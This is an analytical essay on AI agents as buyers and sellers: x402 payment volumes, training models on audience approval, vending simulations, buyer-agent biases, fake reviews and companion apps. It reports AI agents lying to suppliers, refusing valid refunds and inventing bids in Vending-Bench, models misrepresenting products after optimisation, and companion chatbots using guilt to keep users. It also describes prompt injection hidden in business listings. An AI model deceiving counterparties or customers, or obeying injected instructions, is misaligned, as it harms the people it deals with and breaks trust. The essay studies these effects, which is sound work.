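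One much-quoted comparison makes wash trading look bigger than it was. For the same 30 days, the protocol's own website reported $24 million of payments, the data firm Allium found about $3 million on the blockchains, and Artemis's filter left $1.6 million. The filter accounts for only about $1.4 million of the difference. The other $21 million is the gap between the website's count and Allium's, neither of which was filtered for wash trades. Levine attributes that gap to how immature the measurement still is.

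Estimates for longer periods differ too. In April 2026 Coinbase, which created x402, reported $50 million of payments since launch, according to the news site TFTC. That is more than three times the filtered total Visa published for the same month. Copper's *Opening bell*, a market newsletter, attributes 44% of the $52 million on public trackers to November alone, when wallets on Base were paying themselves. Hodge removes self-payments, sellers whose money comes in bulk from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers.

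Bitquery starts from a much larger total because it counts every payment that uses the same signing method, which other businesses also use. In August 2026, 88% of the money went through one contract that moves funds between blockchains.

| Source | Period | Before filtering | After filtering | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levine | 30 days | $24 million or $3 million | $1.6 million | Invests for a crypto fund |
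| Visa | May 2025 to April 2026 | not given in its summary | $15.0 million | Paid for the research and contributed to a rival system |
| Copper | From October 2025 | $52 million | about $29 million, on Base | Crypto firm |
| Hodge | May 2025 to September 2026 | $52.7 million | $25.6 million | Works for TRM Labs, which sells compliance tools |
| Bitquery | August 2026 | $2.59 billion | $317 million without the one contract | Sells blockchain data |

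Levine published a small figure even though he probably had the most to gain from a large one. TRM Labs and Bitquery sell analysis that people want more when a market is confusing, so they may have an incentive to make the gap sound dramatic. Still, different filtering methods put the protocol's lifetime total between $15 million and $29 million.

Only a small part of the $25.6 million that remains after Hodge's filters seems to come from AI agents. A loose test, which counts payers who send varying amounts that average less than a dollar, puts the agents' share at 7.5%, or about $1.9 million. A strict test puts it at 0.6%, or about $150,000. That test also requires months of such activity, and either an entry in a public register of agents or payments to more than one seller. Hodge concedes that these tests may miss agents that do one job and pay one price. People with simple scripts could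 have made most of the wash trades that Artemis flagged, so those trades are not evidence that AI agents learned to pay themselves.

Some payments are also hard for filters to classify because they could be real or fake. On 18 January 2026, thirty new wallets started making payments on another blockchain, Polygon. Over the next two weeks they made 1.93 million of the 2.10 million x402 payments that Four Pillars counted there. Nearly every payment was exactly one cent and went to the same address. Then all thirty wallets slowed down together. Artemis's filter passed about 2.2 million Polygon payments as real in the same two weeks, so it must have passed most of the payments from these wallets. The address takes payments for a service that sells AI agents data from X and similar sites. Somebody may have been testing thirty programs that collect posts, or may have wanted the service to look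 popular. Four Pillars says the blockchain record alone cannot show which explanation is right.

The payments resumed on a larger scale in August, when the same address received 5.7 million payments of one cent, about $57,000 in all. By then, one wallet on Base had paid one address 13.2 million times in 52 days, about three times a second. Bitquery calculates that these two flows make up 83% of the payments it classes as agents' purchases, and that the rest come to about 2.2 million a month.

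Artemis keeps the details of its filter secret so that projects cannot design their payments to avoid it. That is sensible, but it also keeps outsiders from finding out how often the filter is wrong.

Whether sellers last might be a better sign of real customers. Of the 80,642 addresses that received a payment on Base in July, fewer than 6% received another in August. Of the 95 that had received at least a thousand payments, 92 did. A script that pays its owner all year would also pass this test, so it helps to know how many separate buyers each seller has. Bitquery also reports that a checkout service on Base refunded only 70 of about 168,000 payments, and infers that buyers are happy to keep what they bought. But the rate could also be low because sellers who pay themselves don't ask for refunds, or because refunds are hard to get.

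### Sales won with false claims

A real customer pays real money for the $35 bag, so no filter for wash trades would catch the sale. El and Zou's experiment, in which a model started to describe a watch case as silicone after training on customers' reactions, is the most direct test of whether rewarding sales produces such claims. They also trained the same two 8-billion-parameter models to write campaign speeches from congressional candidates' biographies and social media posts from news articles. As with the sales pitches, they trained each model either on the audience's choices alone or on both its choices and its comments.

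GPT-4o-mini simulated the audience. The published example biographies are of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. El and Zou told the writing models to stay faithful to their source material. The models wrote texts for 1,024 new items in each market, and GPT-4o checked those texts.

The gain in the table is the trained model's score against its original version, in percentage points above 50%. The last two columns give the share of texts that GPT-4o flagged for misrepresentation (in sales) or for adding numbers that weren't in the source (in the other two markets).

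| Market | Model | Training | Gain | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | choices | 0.1 | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Sales | Qwen | choices and comments | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | choices | 6.3 | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Sales | Llama | choices and comments | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | choices | 2.4 | 5.70% | 6.97% |
| Elections | Qwen | choices and comments | 3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
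| Elections | Llama | choices | 4.2 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections | Llama | choices and comments | 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | choices | 5.4 | 1.66% | 3.97% |
| Social media | Qwen | choices and comments | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | choices | 2.8 | 7.78% | 6.64% |
| Social media | Llama | choices and comments | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The relative increases sound much larger than the absolute ones. After training on choices, misrepresentation by Qwen rose 57%, from about 9 misleading pitches in 1,024 to about 15. The abstract's most striking figure, a 189% rise in disinformation on social media, is an increase from about 17 posts to 49. One of these posts put the death toll of a bombing at 80 instead of at least 78.

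The abstract's election figures also combine results from two models. The 4.9% gain in votes is from Llama trained with comments, while the 22.3% rise in disinformation and the 12.5% rise in populist language are from Qwen trained on choices alone, whose vote gain was only 2.4 points. For the Llama model, disinformation rose slightly more than the abstract reports, by 26.2%, and populist language rose less, by 8.5% (from 23.0% of speeches to 25.0%). The abstract's social media figures all come from one model.

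It is less clear that false claims won over the audience. After training, Qwen misrepresented products more often but sold almost no more of them. Llama got more likes while inventing fewer numbers. El and Zou report a strong positive correlation between success and harm in eight of ten cases, but each case compares only an untrained model and two trained versions.

With the second audience, which had demographic profiles instead of biographies, the trained models gained between 4 and 7 points in elections, but election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell slightly. Populist language and misrepresentation in sales rose with both audiences. El and Zou suggest that exaggeration and populism may appeal to most people, while other tactics depend on the audience.

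Another possible explanation for the increases is that further training of any kind makes a small model slightly worse at following its instructions to be accurate. One test would be to train a model on randomly chosen pitches and see whether it misrepresents products just as often, but the published comparisons include no such model. Qwen's sales results are what one would expect if this were part of the cause.

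The checks are also rough. For elections and social media, El and Zou define disinformation as any number that is not in the source, which includes harmless numbers and leaves out false claims without numbers. For sales, the checking model classified pitches by whether they supported or played down unfair or deceptive business conduct. Its results matched human judgment on 18 of 20 pitches, and it wrongly flagged none of the 10 acceptable ones. But ten pitches are too few to rule out that it wrongly flags one in a hundred, which would be enough to produce Qwen's entire starting rate.

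The evidence that the trained Llama's pitches also appeal to real people is somewhat weaker than El and Zou's statistics imply. They treat the 925 choices in their human test as independent, but the choices came from 38 people judging 49 products. Nobody told the participants which descriptions were accurate, and El and Zou did not test speeches or posts on people.

The simulated customers also had to buy one of the two products they read about, whereas real shoppers can leave without buying, read reviews or look up the material. El and Zou expect that training on real people's feedback might produce fewer false claims, because people can use outside knowledge and penalise made-up claims.

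Companies that supply models could block some of this training. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on the election task, OpenAI's system rejected the job as unsafe, but it accepted the sales and social media tasks.

### Costs passed to customers and suppliers

Once a customer has paid, a seller can still raise its profit by refusing to fix a problem with the purchase. The company Andon Labs tests AI agents in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation where this is possible. An agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. It negotiates with suppliers, sets prices and answers customers, and its score is the money in the bank at the end. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports that the published score is an average of five runs.

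In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 listed "refund avoidance" among its successful strategies at the end of its year. It had refused refunds for alleged faults in its products, and noted that this saved hundreds of dollars. According to Claude World, a site about Anthropic's models, it also got a 40% discount from a supplier by falsely claiming to be a loyal customer who bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from that supplier. It had ordered from competitors, and it placed only one more order with the supplier.

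Neither action necessarily changes total surplus at the time. The discount moves money from the supplier to the agent, and the refused refund leaves the customer with a loss the seller would otherwise have borne. The wider damage comes later, when suppliers who have met a few false promises stop giving discounts to honest bulk buyers, and a seller who never pays for faulty goods has little reason to stock better ones. The year-end bank balance includes the savings but not the losses of customers and suppliers.

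Claude Opus 5, the newest model with reported results on this test, averaged a record $11,182 in July 2026. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it invented supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, shows that the record and the misconduct came from different tests. Some accounts, including Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*, merge the two tests and present the record as the result of the misconduct.

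Opus 5 set the record while running a business alone. The reports of misconduct mostly concern Vending-Bench Arena, where several agents compete at the same location and where they made and broke price agreements. Opus 5 came second there with about $7,000, behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400. It is unclear from the reports how much of the misconduct also occurred in the record-setting runs.

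Results from other models show no consistent link between dishonesty and profit. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026), relaying a post by OpenAI's chief executive, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 in the Arena with clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 gave up its predecessors' deception and earned less than they had.

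Honesty seems to have hurt the model's result, but the model was also easily exploited by hostile agents, according to a post collected by Backlist. A later model, Claude Fable 5, told a supplier about a cheaper competing quote that did not exist, as Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes. It finished behind both GPT-5.5 and the more honest Opus 4.8 in the Arena, according to the news summary site NeuronFeed.

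These models differ in too many ways for a comparison to show what a lie to a supplier is worth. A better test would run one model many times, with and without a rule that it must honour refunds and tell suppliers the truth, and compare the final balances. The agents also knew they were in a simulation, as Retail Systems notes, so they may have treated customers worse than they would treat real people. According to NeuronFeed, Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud but accepted milder deception, and Andon Labs' researchers thought its limits depended on how easily someone could detect the misconduct rather than on how much harm it did. That pattern would still matter in a real shop, because customers and suppliers can't punish misconduct they never notice.

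How a simulation keeps score determines which of these costs an agent has to bear. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) put newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, in charge of twenty vending machines for 180 simulated days. The score counts cash and unexpired stock, valued at cost, so an agent cannot raise it just by letting the shelves run empty before the end. An agent pays a fine of 1,000 yuan for each expired product it sells, far more than it could earn on a snack. Four of the five models did worse than a simple set of stock-keeping rules. The simulation has no refunds or bargaining with suppliers, so it cannot show whether the newer models would treat customers or suppliers more honestly than Opus 4.6 did.

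## How attention can be won without serving the person or buyer

*Attention* here covers clicks, viewing time and consideration (looking at an offer before choosing). A buyer gives up much less with any of these than with a payment. If a woman values her time at $20 an hour, ten seconds on a web page take up about 6 cents' worth of it, so she will open the page if she expects at least that much benefit. Before a $10 purchase, she has to expect about 180 times as much. She also can't tell whether an article is worth reading until she has started it, so she has to give her attention before she can judge what she gets for it. An AI buyer gives up even less, because looking at one more listing takes only a moment of computing time.

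### When a longer visit is worth less

According to the 2025 review *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, social media companies depend on attention for their advertising revenue. That gives them a reason to want more of it than users would like to give. But *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows that the problem would remain without this motive. It models a platform that only wants its users to be happy, but can only observe how long they stay.

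Each user in the model has two selves. After every post or video, the impulsive self takes another one with probability *p*, whether or not it is worth the time. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to continue. The reflective self stays interested after each item with probability *q*. An item is worth *v* to it on average while it is interested, and nothing for the rest of the visit once it loses interest. With every item, the user also gives up *W*, the value of whatever else they could be doing.

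The reflective self therefore stays interested for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and the impulsive self then continues for another *p*/(1 − *p*). This gives

expected length of visit = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected net value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

With *v* = 2 and *W* = 1, four kinds of content compare as follows:

| Content | *q* | *p* | Items viewed | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
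| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Harder to stop watching | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Harder still | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

The platform can't distinguish the second row from the third, because visits grow from five items to eight in both. The user is better off than before in one case, but loses more than half the value of her visit in the other. If the platform keeps raising *p*, visits grow to ten items. Beyond that point, she expects to lose from visiting and stops coming. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform raises only *p* and stops where visits are longest, the user always ends up gaining nothing.

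Raising *p* isn't always bad, because content that is hard to put down may also be better. Suppose *v* is 2 + *p* instead of 2. The user is then best off when *p* is about 0.55, with visits of 6.2 items and a net value of 6.5. Up to that point, users are better off as visits get longer. But a platform that maximises visit length will keep raising *p* until visits reach 14.5 items, where the net value is again zero.

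The model measures value by the reflective self's preferences, and assumes that this self correctly predicts how visits will go. If that is right, the decision to visit is fairly good evidence of value, much like a purchase, but the length of the visit is poor evidence. Someone who always expects to stay for five minutes, but stays longer, could keep making visits that leave her worse off, even without a habit. A chatbot that ends each answer by offering one more surprising fact raises *p* in the same way as an autoplaying video, and its maker can't tell from the longer conversations whether users wanted the fact.

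### What Twitter's ranking selected

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared what people engage with and what they say they want. Twitter, now X, ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies, retweets or lingering on a tweet for two minutes. In February 2023 Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets this ranking would have shown each person. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

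Milli and colleagues found that participants slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated the political tweets in the ranked feed 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological feed. That second difference is small. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random political tweet from the chronological feed would be rated higher than one from the ranked feed about 55% of the time. The difference in anger was much larger. The people who wrote the ranked political tweets seemed angrier by 0.75 standard deviations, so on the same assumption, the ranked tweet would seem angrier about 70% of the time. Ranked tweets also expressed more hostility to the reader's political opponents and made readers feel worse about those opponents.

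Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site when their feed is ranked. So, at least for political tweets, more engagement was associated with content that users wanted slightly less. The comparison also controls for whom people follow, which earlier studies of angry posts often did not.

The audit has several limits. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally, and they had agreed to install the extension. They judged tweets one by one in a survey instead of scrolling past them. The audit covers one moment in 2023, so it does not measure any effect of the ranking on what people write or whom they follow. Milli and colleagues also cite research on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of ranking on political hostility over up to three months.

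In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) study 715 American users of X. They trace the mismatch between users' feeds and their stated values to tensions within engagement itself, which suggests that predicting engagement better would not remove the mismatch.

### Can people say what they want?

The obvious alternative to ranking by engagement is to rank by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by keeping the ten highest-rated of each participant's roughly twenty tweets. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement ranking. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side, and less hostile because it contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement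 ranking.

Someone may sincerely want to read insults about her opponents, and may still want to after careful thought, which is a serious objection to treating stated preferences as value. People can also give survey answers that make them look good, since an answer takes even less effort than a click.

Milli and colleagues reply that they had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them already selected by engagement, so polite tweets from the other side may have been scarce. They also found that breaking ties between equally rated tweets in favour of the less hostile one, instead of at random, greatly reduced hostility to opponents without giving people more tweets from their own side.

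The second reply works by adding a judgement that the users didn't make. A platform that breaks ties this way has decided that hostility is bad for people, including people who never see the tweet. That seems reasonable, since value as defined here includes effects on others, but a survey of readers alone would not have given the platform a reason to do it.

Twitter's ranking could only select from tweets people had already written, whereas an agent can write its own. In El and Zou's experiment, one of two models made up more numbers after training on simulated likes.

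### The first offer wins

AI buyers don't get bored or angry, which might help them give each offer the attention it deserves. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do, using a simulated market built at Microsoft. Assistant agents represented up to 100 customers, and other agents represented up to 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. The assistants could search, exchange messages, receive offers and pay.

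A customer might want a plate of flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The simulation values a satisfied request at twice the average price of the items, so if the plate normally costs $11, the request is worth $22. An assistant that finds the plate for $10 at a suitable restaurant leaves its customer $12 better off. If the restaurant has no outdoor seating, the customer pays $10 and gets no value.

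Assistants did well when a perfect search gave them the three most suitable businesses, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. With a more realistic search, the commercial models still did better than a buyer who picks the cheapest business with the right menu and ignores amenities.

When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, total customer welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did no better.

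Bansal and colleagues suspect that long lists lead assistants to talk to unsuitable businesses, some of which make the first offer. Assistants took the first offer 60% to 100% of the time, typically 10 to 30 times as often as the third. The smallest gap was 4.5-fold, when GPT-4.1 chose contractors and took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

These ratios measure how often the first offer wins, not how much customers lose. An assistant that takes the first of three equally good offers has done nothing wrong, and people often accept the first reasonable quote from a plumber. The welfare figures are better evidence of harm, but they don't separate the preference for early offers from other mistakes, such as contacting the wrong businesses.

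Businesses also tried to manipulate the assistants through their descriptions. Some claimed fake awards or 50,000 satisfied customers, and some warned of food poisoning at competitors. Others used *prompt injection*, hiding instructions to the AI, such as "always choose this restaurant", in text that it reads as data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these attempts. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, though an aggressive injection had some success against Gemini in the restaurant market. Against GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, injections often won the manipulative business every payment. Fake awards and popularity claims also worked well on the two small models.

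A model that resists deliberate manipulation can still have simpler biases. Sonnet 4.5 was the hardest to manipulate, but in some conditions it took the first offer every time.

### Position, badges and wording

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed three models a mock shop page with two rows of four products. They randomly assigned positions and badges, and slightly changed prices and ratings, to estimate the separate effect of each.

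GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all chose products in the top row of the page more often. GPT-4.1 also favored the first column, Sonnet 4 the middle two and Gemini the right half. An "Overall Pick" badge raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to 24% with Sonnet 4, 20% with GPT-4.1 and 43% with Gemini. A "Sponsored" label lowered it from 10% to 8–9%. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference, and position still had a strong effect when they received a plain text list instead of a page.

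Preferring products with top positions or badges is partly sensible on real websites, because shops tend to put popular products near the top and a platform's badge may reflect good sales and few returns. In the experiment, position and badges carried no information, and nothing the models were given showed this. The same is true of position when a seller has paid for it.

To test the effect of wording, Allouah and colleagues gave an AI seller the sales figures for all eight products and asked it to rewrite one description without inventing features. The product's share of sales rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buyer. Three quarters of the rewrites had no significant effect, but a few had very large effects, such as a 23.6-point gain for a phone case. Some of these gains may have come from telling the buyer something useful.

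Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measure such effects in money. They show a model two equivalent products, add a sentence to one of them, and raise its price until the model chooses it only half the time. Six kinds of added wording each won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, but the price increase needed to cancel their effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. For $100 headphones, the strongest wording would be worth about $21 to the seller.

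Some of this wording, such as "chosen by over 10,000 customers", would be useful information if it were true. But one of the largest premiums was for "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" over "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", which mean the same thing. The test included old models such as GPT-4o, so the exact premiums probably don't apply to current shopping agents.

### Are newer buyers better?

*Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared 7,000 shopping sessions by five AI models with data on human shoppers. The AI agents looked at more products than people did, and a low position in the list reduced their attention to a product less than it reduced people's. They were least likely to look at products in the middle of the list. Using an agent to shop may therefore reduce the effect of rank, even though the agent has biases of its own.

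*Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used much newer buyers, Claude Code with Opus 5 and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. The buyers had to answer questions, such as how many followers an Instagram account has, by choosing one of ten real data tools based on their descriptions. The researchers had already run every tool on every account or product, so they knew which tools could answer which questions. Each tool had a seller agent that could rewrite the tool's description after every round. Its only instruction was to get the tool chosen more often.

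Sellers running on each of five models began to claim more kinds of data, including some that their tools usually failed to return. With four of the models this did little damage, because buyers still chose capable tools. With the fifth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, sellers copied each other's wording until their descriptions were nearly interchangeable. Descriptions of Amazon tools then made an average of 4.7 claims each that the seller's own sample output didn't support, compared with at most 0.8 under the other models.

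The buyers then started to choose by position in the list. Their success rate fell from 89% to about 30% on Amazon questions, where picking at random would have given 28%, and from 77% to 40% on Instagram questions. Real buyers would have had other ways to tell the tools apart, since these buyers saw no prices, reviews or sellers' names and could not learn from one question to the next. Still, it seems that a capable model can show no position bias while the descriptions are informative, then show it once they are not.

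### Competing on speed and presentation

Sellers will spend money on whatever wins sales. In the mildest case in Magentic Marketplace, the first contractor to make an offer won 60% of jobs and the third won about 13%. If there are 100 jobs and each brings $50 of profit, moving from third to first is worth about $2,300. Better workmanship is worth much less to slow contractors, because the assistant has usually hired someone else before receiving their offer. If all the contractors buy faster agents, one of them is still first and the others still have a reason to speed up, while customers get the same repairs a few seconds sooner.

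The effect of position on price competition depends on the buyer. Suppose a seller of a $20 product in the bottom row can spend $5 per sale, either on a discount or on a sponsored place in the top row. Allouah and colleagues' estimates imply that the two options multiply the odds of being chosen roughly as follows, if the estimates hold for a discount that large:

| Buyer | $5 discount | Sponsored place in the top row |
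|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 1.1 |

When the buyer is Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, the seller should pay the platform for a place in the top row. When the buyer is Gemini 2.5 Flash, the seller should cut the price instead, which saves the customer $5. The preference for the top row therefore costs customers money even when they get exactly the product they wanted.

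These biases could be easier to remove than human ones. A marketplace could hold all offers for ten seconds and pass them on together in random order, so an agent that answers in one second would have no advantage over one that takes nine. But a platform that sells places in the top row has little reason to want buyers who ignore placement.

### Buying reviews

Sellers can also buy attention by paying for positive reviews. In *Five Stars Only*, a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, Osborne (2026) describes how sellers recruit reviewers, often through Facebook, and give them free products or commissions for five-star reviews. Some specialised websites also arrange these reviews, using people or bots. Surveys cited in the report suggest that reviews strongly influence the decisions of about 70% of consumers.

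A seller can make AI agents more likely to choose a product by buying a small number of reviews. If a product has 100 reviews that average 4.3 stars, 17 more five-star reviews raise the average to 4.4. In Allouah and colleagues' experiment, an extra 0.1 stars raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to about 15% with Sonnet 4 and 20% with GPT-4.1. If the product costs $10 to make, the 17 reviews cost the seller $170 in goods plus any commissions, and every later buyer sees the higher rating.

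Osborne points out that honest sellers lose business to competitors who buy reviews, and are then tempted to buy them too. The platforms prohibit the practice, but may profit from the extra sales. Canada's Competition Bureau is examining whether Amazon has a "business interest" in leaving fake reviews up, but has made no finding against the company.

### Counterfeit shops

In late 2026, news reports described AI assistants that sent shoppers to fake shops. *AI Shopping Bots Are Falling for AI-Built Scam Stores*, an AI-assisted article by Hayes based on CBS MoneyWatch reporting, gives the example of the streetwear brand Stussy. When asked where to buy its clothes, the AI search service Perplexity recommended a counterfeit shop with a similar web address and called it the brand's official site. A shopper might have checked the address more carefully if she had found the shop in a list of search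 results, but the assistant had told her the goods were authentic.

According to Microsoft research that Hayes cites, criminals can now use AI to set up a fraudulent shop in minutes, which used to take days or weeks. A convincing shop front used to be some evidence of a real business because it took effort to build. It is now much weaker evidence, for both people and agents.

The article's other figures come from companies with something to sell, and they measure different things:

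- Spokeo, which collects and sells data, counted 65 shops imitating 60 brands by 15 November. This says how many fakes it found, and nothing about how many people an assistant sent there.
- Podqi, which monitors infringement for brands, found that more than 18% of AI answers drew on a "fake, infringing or invalid website". That category could include a dead link as well as a counterfeit shop, and Hayes doesn't say what Podqi asked or how many answers it checked.
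- Visa, which processes card payments, found that AI models failed nearly 43% of its shopping tests. The tests concerned whether a model understood what the customer needed and bought something appropriate, so a failure need not involve a fake shop at all.

None of the three figures tells us how often an agent has spent its principal's money at a counterfeit shop.

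## Why people may return to a product that serves them badly

A counterfeit shop may get one payment from a shopper but will rarely get a second. The argument for treating repeat use as a signal of value is that someone who comes back has tried the product and could have gone elsewhere. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's *retention* as the share of a user's next choices that go to that agent after she first tries it. If she tries an assistant on Monday and then uses it for six of her next ten questions, its retention with her is 60%.

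Repeat use is stronger evidence that a product benefits people when those who don't benefit rarely come back. Suppose half the users of an assistant benefit from it, and 80% of them return the next week, compared with 20% of the others. Then 80% of returning users benefit. If the same rates hold the following week, 94% of those who return again benefit. But if something other than value raises the others' return rate from 20% to 60%, only 57% of the users who return after the first week benefit, barely more than the 50% of all users who do. Overall retention rises from 50% to 70%, which the firm would probably take for an improvement.

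People may return to a product that serves them badly because they are used to it, because switching would take money or effort, because everyone else uses it, or because they don't notice the harm.

### Habit and self-control

Economists call a good habit-forming if using it today makes a person want it more tomorrow. That isn't necessarily bad, since playing the piano is habit-forming too. It becomes harmful when people also use the good more than they would have chosen in advance, which economists call a self-control problem. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) calls this combination digital addiction and measures both parts in an experiment with about 2,000 American adults.

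In one experiment, participants installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Researchers offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. Some of their earlier use had therefore depended on habit.

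The researchers also let a random group set daily time limits for themselves, most of which they couldn't override on the spot. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78% set ones that constrained their use and kept those limits until the final weeks. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day. The average participant would have given up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks. Someone who will pay to limit her use of an app is using it more than she wants to, at least by her own earlier judgement.

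Allcott and colleagues combined these results in a model and estimated that removing self-control problems would directly cut use by 22 minutes a day. Because using less today also reduces the desire to use tomorrow, the total reduction grows to 48 minutes a day, or 31% of all use.

In the model, about two thirds of the use of these apps isn't due to self-control problems, so repeat use overstates their value but still partly reflects it. The estimate depends on assumptions about the shape of demand, and comes from volunteers in the first months of the pandemic. The benefits of using the apps less were modest. People paid to cut back scored higher on an index of well-being, mainly because they found it easier to concentrate, but their happiness, anxiety and depression did not change significantly.

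### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

A chatbot can also try to persuade a user to stay when she says goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six apps with chatbots that people use as friends or partners. GPT-4o played a user who chatted briefly and then said goodbye, 200 times on each app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used guilt, curiosity or other emotional pressure to keep the user there. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app owned by a public benefit corporation, never did this.

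They then built their own companion and had 1,161 people chat with it for 15 minutes and say goodbye. It gave one of six replies, and people could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate study, 1,137 people read one such exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Companion's reply | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit (0–100) |
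|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| "I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |

The reply that promised one more thing kept people longest, and readers were no more inclined to quit after it than after a neutral goodbye. In another experiment, this reply made people more curious, but they didn't expect to enjoy continuing any more than people who got a neutral goodbye. A company that tracked both engagement and departures would drop the reply that describes grabbing the user's arm and keep the one that promises one more thing.

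Each person loses little. The extra 82 seconds are worth about 46 cents to someone who values her time at $20 an hour, and asking "what is it?" is ordinary politeness. In data from three chatbots, only 12% to 23% of conversations included a goodbye, although more than half of the longest ones did.

The study also measured only how long people stayed, not whether they came back the next day. De Freitas and colleagues note that companion apps have very long sessions but lose many users over time, so a tactic that lengthens sessions may not improve retention. The audit does not show why the apps reply this way, either. Users write many of the characters on Character.ai, for example, and may have made some of them clingy on purpose.

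### The cost of switching and the advantage of an early start

A woman will find it harder to leave an assistant that has two years of her notes and preferences than one she started using yesterday. If a rival would be worth $3 a month more to her, and moving would take four hours of her time at $20 an hour, she would need more than two years to recover the $80. It makes sense for her to stay, and she would still stay if her current assistant got slightly worse. Her continued use shows only that the rival isn't better by enough to justify moving. Part of her reason to stay is real value, because the notes make the assistant more useful to her. The rest depends on whether she could take the notes with her.

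An early start can matter even when users can switch freely. Kim and colleagues simulated a market in which ten users asked AI systems factual questions. At each step, five of the users chose a system, favouring those that had given them correct answers and occasionally trying another. Six systems competed for 100 steps before a seventh joined for 100 more. In one run the latecomer was Qwen3, which scored highest on a benchmark of the same questions. In the other it was DeepSeek V3.2, which had a middling score.

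The table shows each system's share of the questions in the second hundred steps, when all seven were competing. The expected share is what a system would get if users divided their questions in proportion to benchmark scores.

| System | Benchmark score | Expected share | Share if present from the start | Share if it entered late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 60.2 | 28.9% | 57.8% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 27.6 | 13.2% | 11.6% | 12.0% |

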